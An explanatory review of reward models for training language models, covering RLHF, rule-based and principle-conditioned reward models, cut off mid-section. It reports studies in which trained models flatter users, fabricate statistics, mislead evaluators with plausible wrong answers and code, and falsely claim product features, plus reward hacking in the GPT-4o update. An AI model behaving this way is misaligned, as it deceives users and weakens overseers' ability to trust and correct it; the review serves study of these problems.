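# Rule-based reward models: what written rules capture of helpfulness and harmlessness, and how to design and check them

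## Training on human approval, and answers that look helpful but mislead

A rule-based reward model is a program, usually a language model, that scores another language model's answers against written rules for what an answer must or must not do. A rule can be as narrow as a ban on quoting drug doses or as broad as a demand for honesty. Developers use the scores to train the other model, called the policy, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

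Rule-based reward models grew out of dissatisfaction with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older technique that is still widely used. In RLHF, the score comes from a preference reward model, which predicts the answer people would choose and has no written rule in its input. Both techniques aim for answers that are helpful and harmless. A helpful answer gives the person asking what they need, which normally includes being correct. A harmless answer does no damage to that person or anyone else, whereas a harmful one might explain how to commit a crime or encourage a dangerous delusion. The two aims can conflict, since a flat refusal is often harmless but seldom helpful. Neither word has an agreed, measurable definition, so in practice they are defined by whoever supplies the reward, which in RLHF means the people who compare the answers.

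### From comparisons to a reward

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a formula for a good answer is extremely hard to write, but people can often recognise a good answer when they see one. Annotators therefore read a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. It is less clear how reliably they do this, because the same paper cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no figure for agreement between annotators.

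A preference reward model then learns to predict the choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the widely used form, the Bradley-Terry model. In it, the probability that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

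If two answers have equal scores, people are predicted to choose each one half the time. If one answer leads by one point, people are predicted to choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores $r$ until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Each data point shows only which answer was chosen, so an annotator who picked an answer for its accuracy contributes the same data point as one who picked it for its warmth.

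In the last step developers train the policy to score highly, and subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the starting model. Penalizing this divergence keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are most reliable. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty. The ideal policy gives each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

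Suppose, for illustration, that a starting model agrees with a user's mistaken belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and that the agreeing answers score one point higher. The trained policy agrees 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 65% of the time with $\beta = 2$. Although nobody asked for a policy that endorses errors, training made agreement more common because agreeing answers earned more reward.

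This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while moving away from what the designers wanted it to measure. The fault in the example is sycophancy, which means affirming a user's stated or implied belief against the facts. Sycophancy is one way to produce a misleading answer, meaning one that people approve of even though it is wrong or leaves them with a false belief.

RLHF can also reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under weak optimisation, sycophancy grows when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones, and falls when they earn a lower one. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can matter more than the average. If the starting model almost never repeats the user's mistake, training has little sycophancy to amplify. To measure how often rewards favour agreement, they took factual questions to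 which a user had added a wrong suggestion, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of samples, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. A policy optimised against these reward models would therefore get worse on about a third of such questions, even though correcting answers scored higher on most of them.

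### Approval without correctness

Besides sycophancy, which concerns what users already believe, a policy might learn to argue better for its own mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests this possibility and distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is what developers want, such as a correct answer or a working program, and establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit. The human reward is the verdict of ordinary evaluators, who are short of time and miss subtle errors. The training reward is an automatic approximation of that verdict, fast enough to compute many thousands of times. A policy that exploits flaws in the training reward may also exploit human evaluators, because the training reward reproduces the weaknesses in their judgment.

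The experiment used two tasks on which the true reward is available. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The team cut each question down to two options, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program had to pass every test to count as correct. The policy was Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. For reading, the team tried a task-specific reward model, which imitated earlier human verdicts on such arguments, and a general one trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, the training reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

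Thirty-five readers and ten computing students then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Approval rose in every setup and correctness hardly moved. Wen and colleagues report the following changes, where the last column counts wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right:

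| Task and training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's main results, increases of 24.1 and 18.3 points in false positives, come from the first and last rows. Laziness does not explain the increases, because readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. On the reading task, the trained policy supported wrong answers with invented statistics and argued consistently, whereas the untrained one sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained policy's programs had fewer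 helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one example, its program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program was more readable and passed 58.3% of the official tests, but was quickly rejected.

In an experiment reported in an appendix, the team trained on the true reward instead. Correctness rose, approval rose a little or fell, and the increase in false positives was much smaller. On the reading task, the policy's explanations were often unconvincing because the reward did not depend on their quality, and evaluators tended to answer that they were unsure. This suggests that the problem comes from the gap between the training reward and the true one, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

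These results are from 2024 and come from small models, and part of them has since been seriously challenged. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task received the question, the options and the argument, but never the passage, so they could not tell a correct answer from a plausible one. The policy received only a small fraction of the passage. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and rated some 86 to 88% of the cut ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. Training could therefore improve little except the argument. In the original runs, correctness was about 52% before training and about 50% after, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

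Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 for its longer context, and had the policy reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model and prompts, correctness stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return, so that result depended on more than the cuts. The original paper's first author told them that the cuts followed earlier experiments, in which human judges could not read the whole text either. They reply that those judges had other aids, including a tool that checked quotations.

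The reading figures therefore describe a reward and a policy that both lacked the facts, so they support a narrower claim than the paper's title. The programming result is more reliable because its reward came from running the code, although truncation also affected about a third of the problem statements there. Nobody in this exchange has repeated the human evaluations. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback gives a policy an incentive to mislead, and question only how far standard RLHF causes it to do so.

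A later experiment at least partly avoids the missing-facts objection. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant in a simulated shop, where customers could see prices but had to ask about features. The team controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the requested feature in 11.8% of the cases where its own data ruled this out. After RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, it did so in 67.9%. Where it had no data on the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The team also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the model's internal beliefs, which deteriorated much less than its claims to customers. The models were again small, and another language model, not a person, classified the claims, but training made the assistant's statements less accurate even when it had the correct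 information.

The extreme case is a reward for persuasion with no component for truth, which can make a model fabricate more. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes small Qwen3 models rewarded only for shifting a receiver's belief. In one test against a stubborn receiver, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Developers of assistants do not train on persuasion alone, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary products. Larger commercial models show a milder version of the effect without any such training. In the political conversations of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the most persuasive prompt, which told models to pack in information, lowered the share of their claims that were accurate.

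### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. According to OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

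The second post explains that OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer, and that the weights between them shape the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had until then limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not separate out the effect of each change.

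The update did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. The evaluation missed the same problem as the reward because both relied on whether people were pleased.

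Chandna and colleagues stress that this case differs from the laboratory studies in who gave the feedback. Paid annotators usually judge answers to other people's prompts, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up is judging an answer to their own prompt and may share the misconception it confirms. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from the person who wrote the prompt yields more sycophantic rewards for this reason, though they have not tested it. An experiment with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026, fits this conjecture. According to a second-hand account in Lee (2026), *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, participants who had talked with a flattering AI became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they also trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again. Such users approve sincerely, but their approval is a poor guide to whether the answer helped them.

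In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that OpenAI had retired GPT-4o. According to the article, OpenAI said sycophancy fell by more than two-thirds with GPT-5, and outside researchers also measured improvements, but experts still considered AI-related delusions an industry-wide problem.

### From approval to written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should act, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But a written rule affects training only if something scores answers against it. Thumbs-up ratings do not depend on the Model Spec, and none of the tests before release measured compliance with that part of it.

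Rule-based reward models are built on the proposal that developers should write down what makes one answer better than another. A comparison records only which answer was preferred, whereas a rule states the reason, so developers can read it, dispute it and change it. They can also write rules that penalise faults annotators tend to reward. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper, makes the strongest claim for this approach. It argues that asking "which response is better?" forces annotators to combine many considerations into one choice, that their choices end up favouring agreement with the user because agreement resembles quality, and that collecting more comparisons cannot fix this. Prohibitions, it argues, would avoid the problem. Measurements by Shapira and colleagues suggest that this claim goes too far, since the reward models they tested favoured correction on most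 prompts, so better comparison data evidently can help. They still see their analysis as support for supervision by explicit rules, as a way to avoid inheriting annotators' biases.

They also derive a correction to the reward that subtracts a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. This rule is clear, but to apply it a developer needs a grader, a model that decides whether a given answer breaks the rule. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse a belief through which facts it mentions, so the grader will make mistakes, and a policy under training may learn to exploit them. Even a grader that makes no mistakes is not enough if the rule covers too little. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, with no human judgement involved. The policy met that criterion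 but still produced broken programs that looked sound to the people checking them.

Developers have tried several ways of putting rules into the reward. In DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow and Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model is given the text of a rule or principle and judges answers against it. Rule-based rewards instead compute the score from yes-or-no questions about the answer. Each of these designs can replace an annotator's unexplained choice with a stated standard. They leave open whether that standard captures what people mean by helpful and harmless, and how to write and test rules that a policy cannot satisfy while misleading users.

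## Reward models that take a written rule as input

The most direct way to make a reward model apply a written rule is to include the rule's text in its input and train it to judge whether an answer complies. The model still needs examples of compliance and violation, because a language model may apply "do not offer financial advice" differently from how the rule's author intended. Designs differ mainly in who supplies those examples and in when, if ever, the rule's text is dropped from the input.

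### Sparrow's rule classifier

DeepMind's Sparrow, which is based on the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla, answers factual questions and can search the web for evidence. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, divided the goals of helpful, correct and harmless dialogue into 23 rules. Some rules only prohibit something, such as threatening statements. Others are more detailed, such as the rule on medical advice, which forbids giving it, requires the agent to suggest a doctor instead, and permits general questions about biology and medicine.

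The team based the helpfulness rules on faults it saw in the base model, such as repetition. The base model seldom produced harmful language unprovoked, so the team based the harm rules on published classifications of harmful language. An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. Every rule had to be short and make sense by itself, because annotators saw a different one in each conversation.

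To collect labels, the team showed a paid participant one rule and asked them to talk the model into breaking it. The same participant then rated the result on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The team discarded the "unsure" ratings and merged the others into two classes. The probing produced 14,576 dialogues and turned up violations that would rarely occur in ordinary conversation. But because participants had just been trying to cause a violation, they may have been quick to label the result as one.

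The classifier trained on these labels has the form

$$r(x,y) \in [0,1]$$

where $x$ is a dialogue and $y$ is a rule (not an answer, as in the formulas for preference reward models). The output estimates the probability that Sparrow broke rule $y$ at any point in $x$. In practice, a copy of Chinchilla receives the dialogue, followed by a question asking whether Sparrow followed the rule, with the rule's text inserted. Training makes "Yes" or "No" more likely, depending on the human label. One model therefore covers all 23 rules. The dialogue comes before the rule in the prompt, so the computer can process it once and reuse the result for every rule.

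Besides the classifier, the team trained a preference reward model on comparisons in which people picked the best of several candidate replies without reference to any rule. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the policy on both models' scores together. Training on preferences alone made people like the replies much more, but also made the policy break more rules. When the team added the rule scores and included adversarial conversations in the training data, violations fell and people still clearly preferred the replies to the base model's.

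In the final test, participants tried to make Sparrow break one of the 18 rules on harm and correctness, and succeeded in 8% of conversations. The rate varied widely between rules. Training did not improve Sparrow's results on the rules about stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions or insults.

Glaese and colleagues offer three explanations. Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support a medical or financial answer, or even a stereotype. The team had collected less data on some rules to protect annotators from distressing material. Many of the people who chose between replies had not worked on the rule tasks, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it.

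Scarce data explains the five failures poorly, given the team's own counts. The medical and legal rules are among the failures, yet the team collected 1,168 and 1,022 ratings for them, compared with 517 for threats and 284 for sexual aggression, which are not. Scarce data is a better explanation for stereotypes, insults and microaggressions, which have between 515 and 562 ratings each. However, annotators also agreed poorly about what counts as a microaggression, so more labels of the same quality might not have helped.

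If preference annotators who have not seen the rule prefer a confident medical answer to a referral, the preference reward model learns to score that answer highly. It then rewards the policy for behaviour that the rule-based model penalises, and giving the rule's text to the rule-based model does not correct the preference model.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, used no human labels for harm. Instead, language models judged harm using a short list of principles called a constitution. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The team wrote 16 principles for each of the method's two stages and acknowledges choosing them in an ad hoc way.

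The first stage produces a better starting policy. It begins with a model trained only to be helpful, which will comply with harmful requests. The team gave it prompts from red teaming, in which people try to draw out harmful output. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The team then asked it to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and then to rewrite the reply without those things. The rewritten version advised against the hacking and mentioned the legal risk. The team ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts.

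The principles seem to have had fairly little influence on this stage. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In an example about shoplifting, the fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the user had not mentioned children. The revisions usually removed the harm anyway, most of it in the first round. Large models did about as well when they revised without a critique, and a longer list of principles did not raise the harmlessness scores. A general instruction to remove harmful content may have accounted for most of the improvement.

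The reward comes from the second stage. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two replies labelled A and B, and one principle drawn at random. One of the principles asks which reply is less harmful, and says to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. The feedback model's probabilities for the two letters, rescaled to sum to one, become the label:

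$$p_A = \frac{P(\text{A} \mid x, y_A, y_B, c)}{P(\text{A} \mid x, y_A, y_B, c) + P(\text{B} \mid x, y_A, y_B, c)}$$

Here $c$ is the principle. The team made one such comparison for each of the 182,831 prompts, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained an ordinary preference reward model on the mixture. For the AI-labelled pairs, training pushes $\sigma(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B))$ towards $p_A$.

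The principle $c$ affects the label, but it is not an input to the reward model $r$. During reinforcement learning, $r$ receives only a prompt and a reply, as in RLHF. The constitution affects the scores only through a tendency, stored in the parameters of $r$, to prefer the kinds of reply that won comparisons under it.

That tendency is an average. Suppose a safe but preachy reply gets a 90% chance of being the better one under one principle, and 30% under another that warns against preachiness. If the two come up equally often on similar pairs, the best fit is 60%, a mild preference that matches neither principle. Bai and colleagues report that mixing principles this way made the reward model noticeably more robust than using the same one throughout. However, nobody can tell from the finished model which principle a reply violated. A change to the wording also has no effect until the developer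 produces new comparisons and retrains the reward model. Doing so takes no new human labels for harm, which fits the team's aim of faster revision.

In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing a reply. The reasoning usually led it to settle firmly on one reply, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels became more extreme. The team therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. The largest score difference a reward model can learn from such a label is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 points. A reply with instructions for a weapon and a reply that is merely rude can then score below the preferred reply by the same margin, so the limit removed most of the information about how serious a violation was.

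Crowdworkers evaluated the policies by talking to two models at once and choosing between their replies at every turn. The team converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players and are meaningful only as differences. At a given level of helpfulness, the policies trained on AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human labels for harm. They were also almost never evasive, and explained their objections where the older models gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that". The variant with step-by-step reasoning was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

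The comparison was not quite even. The team told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, but the competing policy was trained on human labels collected when workers had no such instruction and tended to reward evasion. Some of the advantage therefore came from a better definition of harmlessness, regardless of who applied it. Written principles still made that definition easier to adopt, because Anthropic could add it to a constitution by rewriting a few sentences, whereas the human dataset would have needed new labels.

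Long training led to reward hacking, with some policies becoming too harsh with users or adding stock reassurance to most replies to red-team prompts. When asked whether white people are superior, one policy correctly rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and judged from reading samples that this helped.

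### Following a principle chosen at run time

A company may want brief replies from a customer-service bot and detailed ones from a research assistant, so the same two answers should rank in opposite orders in the two products. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, set out to build a reward model that could do this without retraining. They define the task through a scoring function

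$$S(P, Q, X_i) \rightarrow \mathbb{R}$$

where $P$ is a principle in ordinary language, $Q$ is the prompt and $X_i$ is one of several candidate answers. Compared with a preference reward model, the only new input is $P$. The hard requirement is that the scores change appropriately when $P$ changes and $Q$ and $X_i$ do not, including for principles that were absent from training. An earlier system, SALMON, had already used a reward model that took instructions, but Yu and colleagues note that its developers released neither that model nor its training data.

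The team wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 of them for training. To label the data, four large language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored and ranked a set of answers by how well each followed the principle. An algorithm then searched for the longest ranking in which enough of the models, for instance three of the four, supported every pairwise order, and dropped the answers that would break this consensus. This produced about 4,000 training examples, which no person checked.

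RewardAnything is a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning, then a score for each answer, then a ranking. The team trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those with above-average rewards for the group. Agreement with the four judges made up 85% of the reward and correct formatting the rest. The penalty for putting two answers in the wrong order was larger when their consensus scores were further apart. If three answers have scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two brings a larger penalty than swapping the last two. Reinforcement learning was very important, since plain supervised training on the same data left the model less accurate than the original Qwen3-8B.

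On the team's own benchmark of unseen principles, RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1 at 82.5% and well above the untrained model at 71.3%. A version trained and run without principles scored 67.4%, but this is limited evidence because the correct order depends on the principle, so a model that never receives it is bound to do badly.

RewardAnything's headline result was on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers to incorrect ones, including hard cases where the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long and nicely formatted. Given a principle that put accuracy ahead of style and length, RewardAnything scored 86.4%, which its paper presented as the best result so far. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, traced that number to an averaging error and corrected it to 83.1%, which matches the average of the four subject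 scores in the original paper. The corrected score is just below the 83.9% scored by RM-R1, which has four times as many parameters. It is still a strong result for a small model, and RewardAnything's scores on the hard cases remain far above those of ordinary preference reward models.

In a case study, the team trained Qwen3-8B on RewardAnything's scores, using 2,000 prompts and no preference data. RewardAnything scored responses against a single principle the team wrote: refuse harmful requests, refuse few safe ones, and refuse gently while offering alternatives. Compared with the original model and with one trained on a leading preference reward model, the new policy refused slightly fewer safe requests and more often offered the user something constructive, while still refusing unsafe requests at a high rate. GPT-4.1 also rated its general writing higher, but this is not independent evidence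 because GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges used in training the reward model.

#### Principles taken from human feedback

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted principles that came from people. Their method, reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF), starts from a public dataset in which more than 7,000 annotators wrote short paragraphs about the strengths and faults of model answers. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, listed the principles each paragraph touched on and recorded whether the answer met them. For example, if an annotator complained that a program lacked comments, DeepSeek-V3 produced a principle about including comments and the verdict "no". It also had to quote the passage that supported each verdict, and the team discarded verdicts whose quotation did not resemble anything in the paragraph.

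The team also removed the 13.8% of verdicts that said "partially", because annotators' wording did not reliably indicate degree. They kept a principle only if every annotator of the same answer had raised something similar in meaning. These filters reduced about 1.2 million extracted principles to roughly 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that several annotators shared. These include 1,414 distinct principles, more than half of which are a single word, such as "clarity". When three volunteers checked a sample of 126, their majority verdict agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases.

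The reward model receives a prompt, one answer and one principle, and is trained to reply "Yes" or "No". Its score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two words:

$$R = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and "No" 10%, the reward is about 2.2. If the two are equally likely, the reward is zero. The score measures the model's confidence that the answer meets the principle, not how fully the answer meets it. A fast version built on Llama-3.3-70B produces only "Yes" or "No" and takes less than a tenth of a second. A slower version built on Qwen3-32B reasons first and takes more than ten seconds.

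Wang and colleagues compared these with RewardAnything and with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. JudgeBench, like RM-Bench, mainly tests whether a model picks the correct answer.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no principle in the input | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| RLBFF, one-word version | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| RLBFF, reasoning version | 86.2% | 81.4% |
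| RewardAnything | 83.1% | 62.6% |

The reasoning version of RLBFF's reward model led the JudgeBench leaderboard in September 2025. RewardAnything did poorly on that benchmark because the order of the answers affects its choices. It grades several answers side by side, and it picked the correct one 77.1% of the time when that answer came first but only 65.1% when it came second. JudgeBench counts a case as solved only if the model gets it right in both orders. RLBFF's model grades each answer separately, so the order doesn't affect its grades.

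The experimenters also helped the one-word version by choosing a fitting principle for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, its JudgeBench score fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, only two points above the Bradley-Terry model. So part of the benefit depends on knowing which principle suits the question. The gap between the two models was equally small on the team's own test of individual principles (91.6% against 89.5%), which suggests that people tend to prefer answers with these qualities anyway.

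The benefit was clearer when the team used the reasoning version to train a policy. On Arena Hard v2, which compares answers to difficult prompts with those of a reference model, Qwen3-32B rose from 44.0 to 55.6, but only to 47.5 when trained on the Bradley-Terry model's scores. The policy was never given the principles, so it could learn what they required only from the scores.

#### Principles written by the reward model

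DeepSeek-GRM often appears in the same company, but it handles principles differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, began with the familiar arrangement, in which principles $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are given to the model along with the query and the answers. They then moved the principles from the input to the output:

$$\{p_i\} \sim p_\theta(x, \{y_i\}), \qquad C \sim r_\theta(x, \{y_i\}, \{p_i\})$$

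The model is a single network that first writes principles suited to the query $x$ and the answers $y_i$, then writes a critique $C$ that applies them and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

The team trained the model to write principles, rather than simply asking it for them, because of a preliminary experiment. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with principles it had written itself, and 77.8% with principles the team had filtered to keep those that led to the correct verdict. The smaller Gemma-2-27B gained more, going from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with filtered ones. Some of the gain from filtering is circular because the filter relied on the correct answers, but the experiment suggests that a poorly chosen principle helps little.

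The team first fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on sampled principles and critiques that led to correct verdicts, leaving out queries that the model always got right. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. When there are several answers, the reward is 1 if the answer that the dataset marks as best gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise. The reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label, not on whether the principles are sensible or the critique applies them faithfully.

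Because the model writes new principles each time it runs, the team could improve its verdicts by running it repeatedly and adding up the scores. Across benchmarks of preference and correctness, the model averaged 69.9% with a single run and 71.0% with 32. Using a second reward model to discard the half of the runs it rated less reliable raised the average to 72.8%, above GPT-4o's 71.3%. Without writing principles, the model averaged 67.5% with a single run. Principles thus help this model predict which answer a dataset prefers, but they do not give developers control over the standard. Wang and colleagues point out that users of DeepSeek-GRM cannot substitute their own principles.

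### Where a rule can lose its meaning

Sparrow's rule on medical advice is useful for comparing the designs because it contains a prohibition, an alternative and an exception. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. One reply explains in general terms how the drugs interact and suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor, while another recommends a dose.

Sparrow's classifier receives the whole rule each time it scores a conversation. It is trained to reproduce participants' ratings, so whether it classifies the first reply as permitted general information depends on where they drew that line. If they drew it inconsistently, the classifier learns an unclear boundary for the exception, even though the exception's wording is in the input. One advantage is that the classifier judges each reply on its own, so both can pass or both can fail.

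In Constitutional AI, the feedback model instead divides its probability between two replies, and the label looks much the same whether the rejected reply recommended an overdose or was slightly less tactful. If the medical rule were one of 16 principles, it would also influence only about one comparison in 16, and most of those would have nothing to do with medicine. Averaging over all the comparisons could easily hide an exception that matters in only a few cases.

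With RewardAnything, a developer can supply the full rule, including the exception, and the model is trained to apply rules it has not seen before. But four language models determine what counts as following the principle, and the consensus step removes answers on which they disagree. Borderline replies are the most likely to cause disagreement, and they are the ones for which an exception needs interpreting. RLBFF loses similar cases because it discards partial fulfilment, such as a reply that gives general information but then includes a dose. More than 95% of RLBFF's distinct principles are at most three words long, so a rule with an alternative and an exception is very different from anything in its training data.

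DeepSeek-GRM might never apply the rule. It could write principles about clarity and completeness, and rate the reply with the dose higher because it answers the question directly. If the dataset's annotators had preferred that reply, training would reinforce that judgement.

The designs also differ in what a developer must redo after finding such a fault and rewriting the rule. RewardAnything and RLBFF use the new wording the next time they score an answer. Sparrow's classifier also accepts the new wording, but its labels were collected under the old one, so the team would probably need a new round of probing to trust the scores. Constitutional AI requires new machine-made comparisons and a new preference reward model. In every case, the developer has to retrain the policy before its behaviour changes.

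## Rewards computed from yes-or-no questions

When a reward model gives a single judgement on a whole rule, developers cannot see how it weighed the rule's parts. They can instead break the rule into small factual questions about the answer and calculate the reward from the replies. In the example about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, the questions might be "Does the answer recommend a dose?" and "Does it suggest asking a pharmacist?" A language model still answers these questions, but the developer can see each reply and how much it counted towards the reward.

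OpenAI built a reward of this kind to control when and how its models refuse requests. Other developers have since applied the idea to medicine, science and research tasks by writing a separate list of criteria for each prompt.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe the problem that led OpenAI to the method. Safety instructions for annotators are hard to make complete, and annotators fill the gaps with their own judgement. When ranking answers to messages about self-harm, for instance, some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. Correcting such a preference usually requires new labels. The team also thought that constitutional AI left the model too much discretion, because a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful"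 doesn't define harm.

OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

#### From policies to propositions

The method starts from two documents, one of which, the content policy, classifies requests. In the experiments, this policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and divided each area into categories. For example, a request for malware and a request to summarise a news report about a crime both concern crime but belong to different categories.

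The behaviour policy then assigns each category one of three response types:

- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help, and nothing more.
- **Soft refusal:** an empathetic reply to someone who may harm themselves, which encourages them to seek help but does not provide methods.
- **Comply:** a full answer, including to safe requests on sensitive subjects.

Mu and colleagues assume that both documents come from earlier deliberation and do not study how to write them. The reward can therefore enforce a poor policy as easily as a good one.

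Next, the team translated the policies into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. It did so because, in its experience, language models judge a specific question, such as whether a text contains an apology, more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. The same proposition can count for or against an answer depending on the response type, as these examples show:

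| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| Judges the user's request or values | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Feature only |
| States that the model cannot comply | Required | Desired | Feature only |
| Encourages seeking professional help | Undesired | Required | Feature only |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | Must be false | Not used | Not used |
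| Answers completely and accurately | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |

"Feature only" means that the proposition can affect the score but doesn't help sort the answer into one of the quality classes described below.

The fifth row is debatable. Under these rules, a refusal that explains itself or suggests a safe alternative counts as worse than a curt one. But Anthropic told its crowdworkers to prefer less evasive replies, and RewardAnything's refusal principle called for alternatives. All three teams wanted harmless refusals but disagreed about what a helpful refusal contains. Splitting a rule into propositions makes that disagreement easy to find but doesn't settle it.

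#### From propositions to a score

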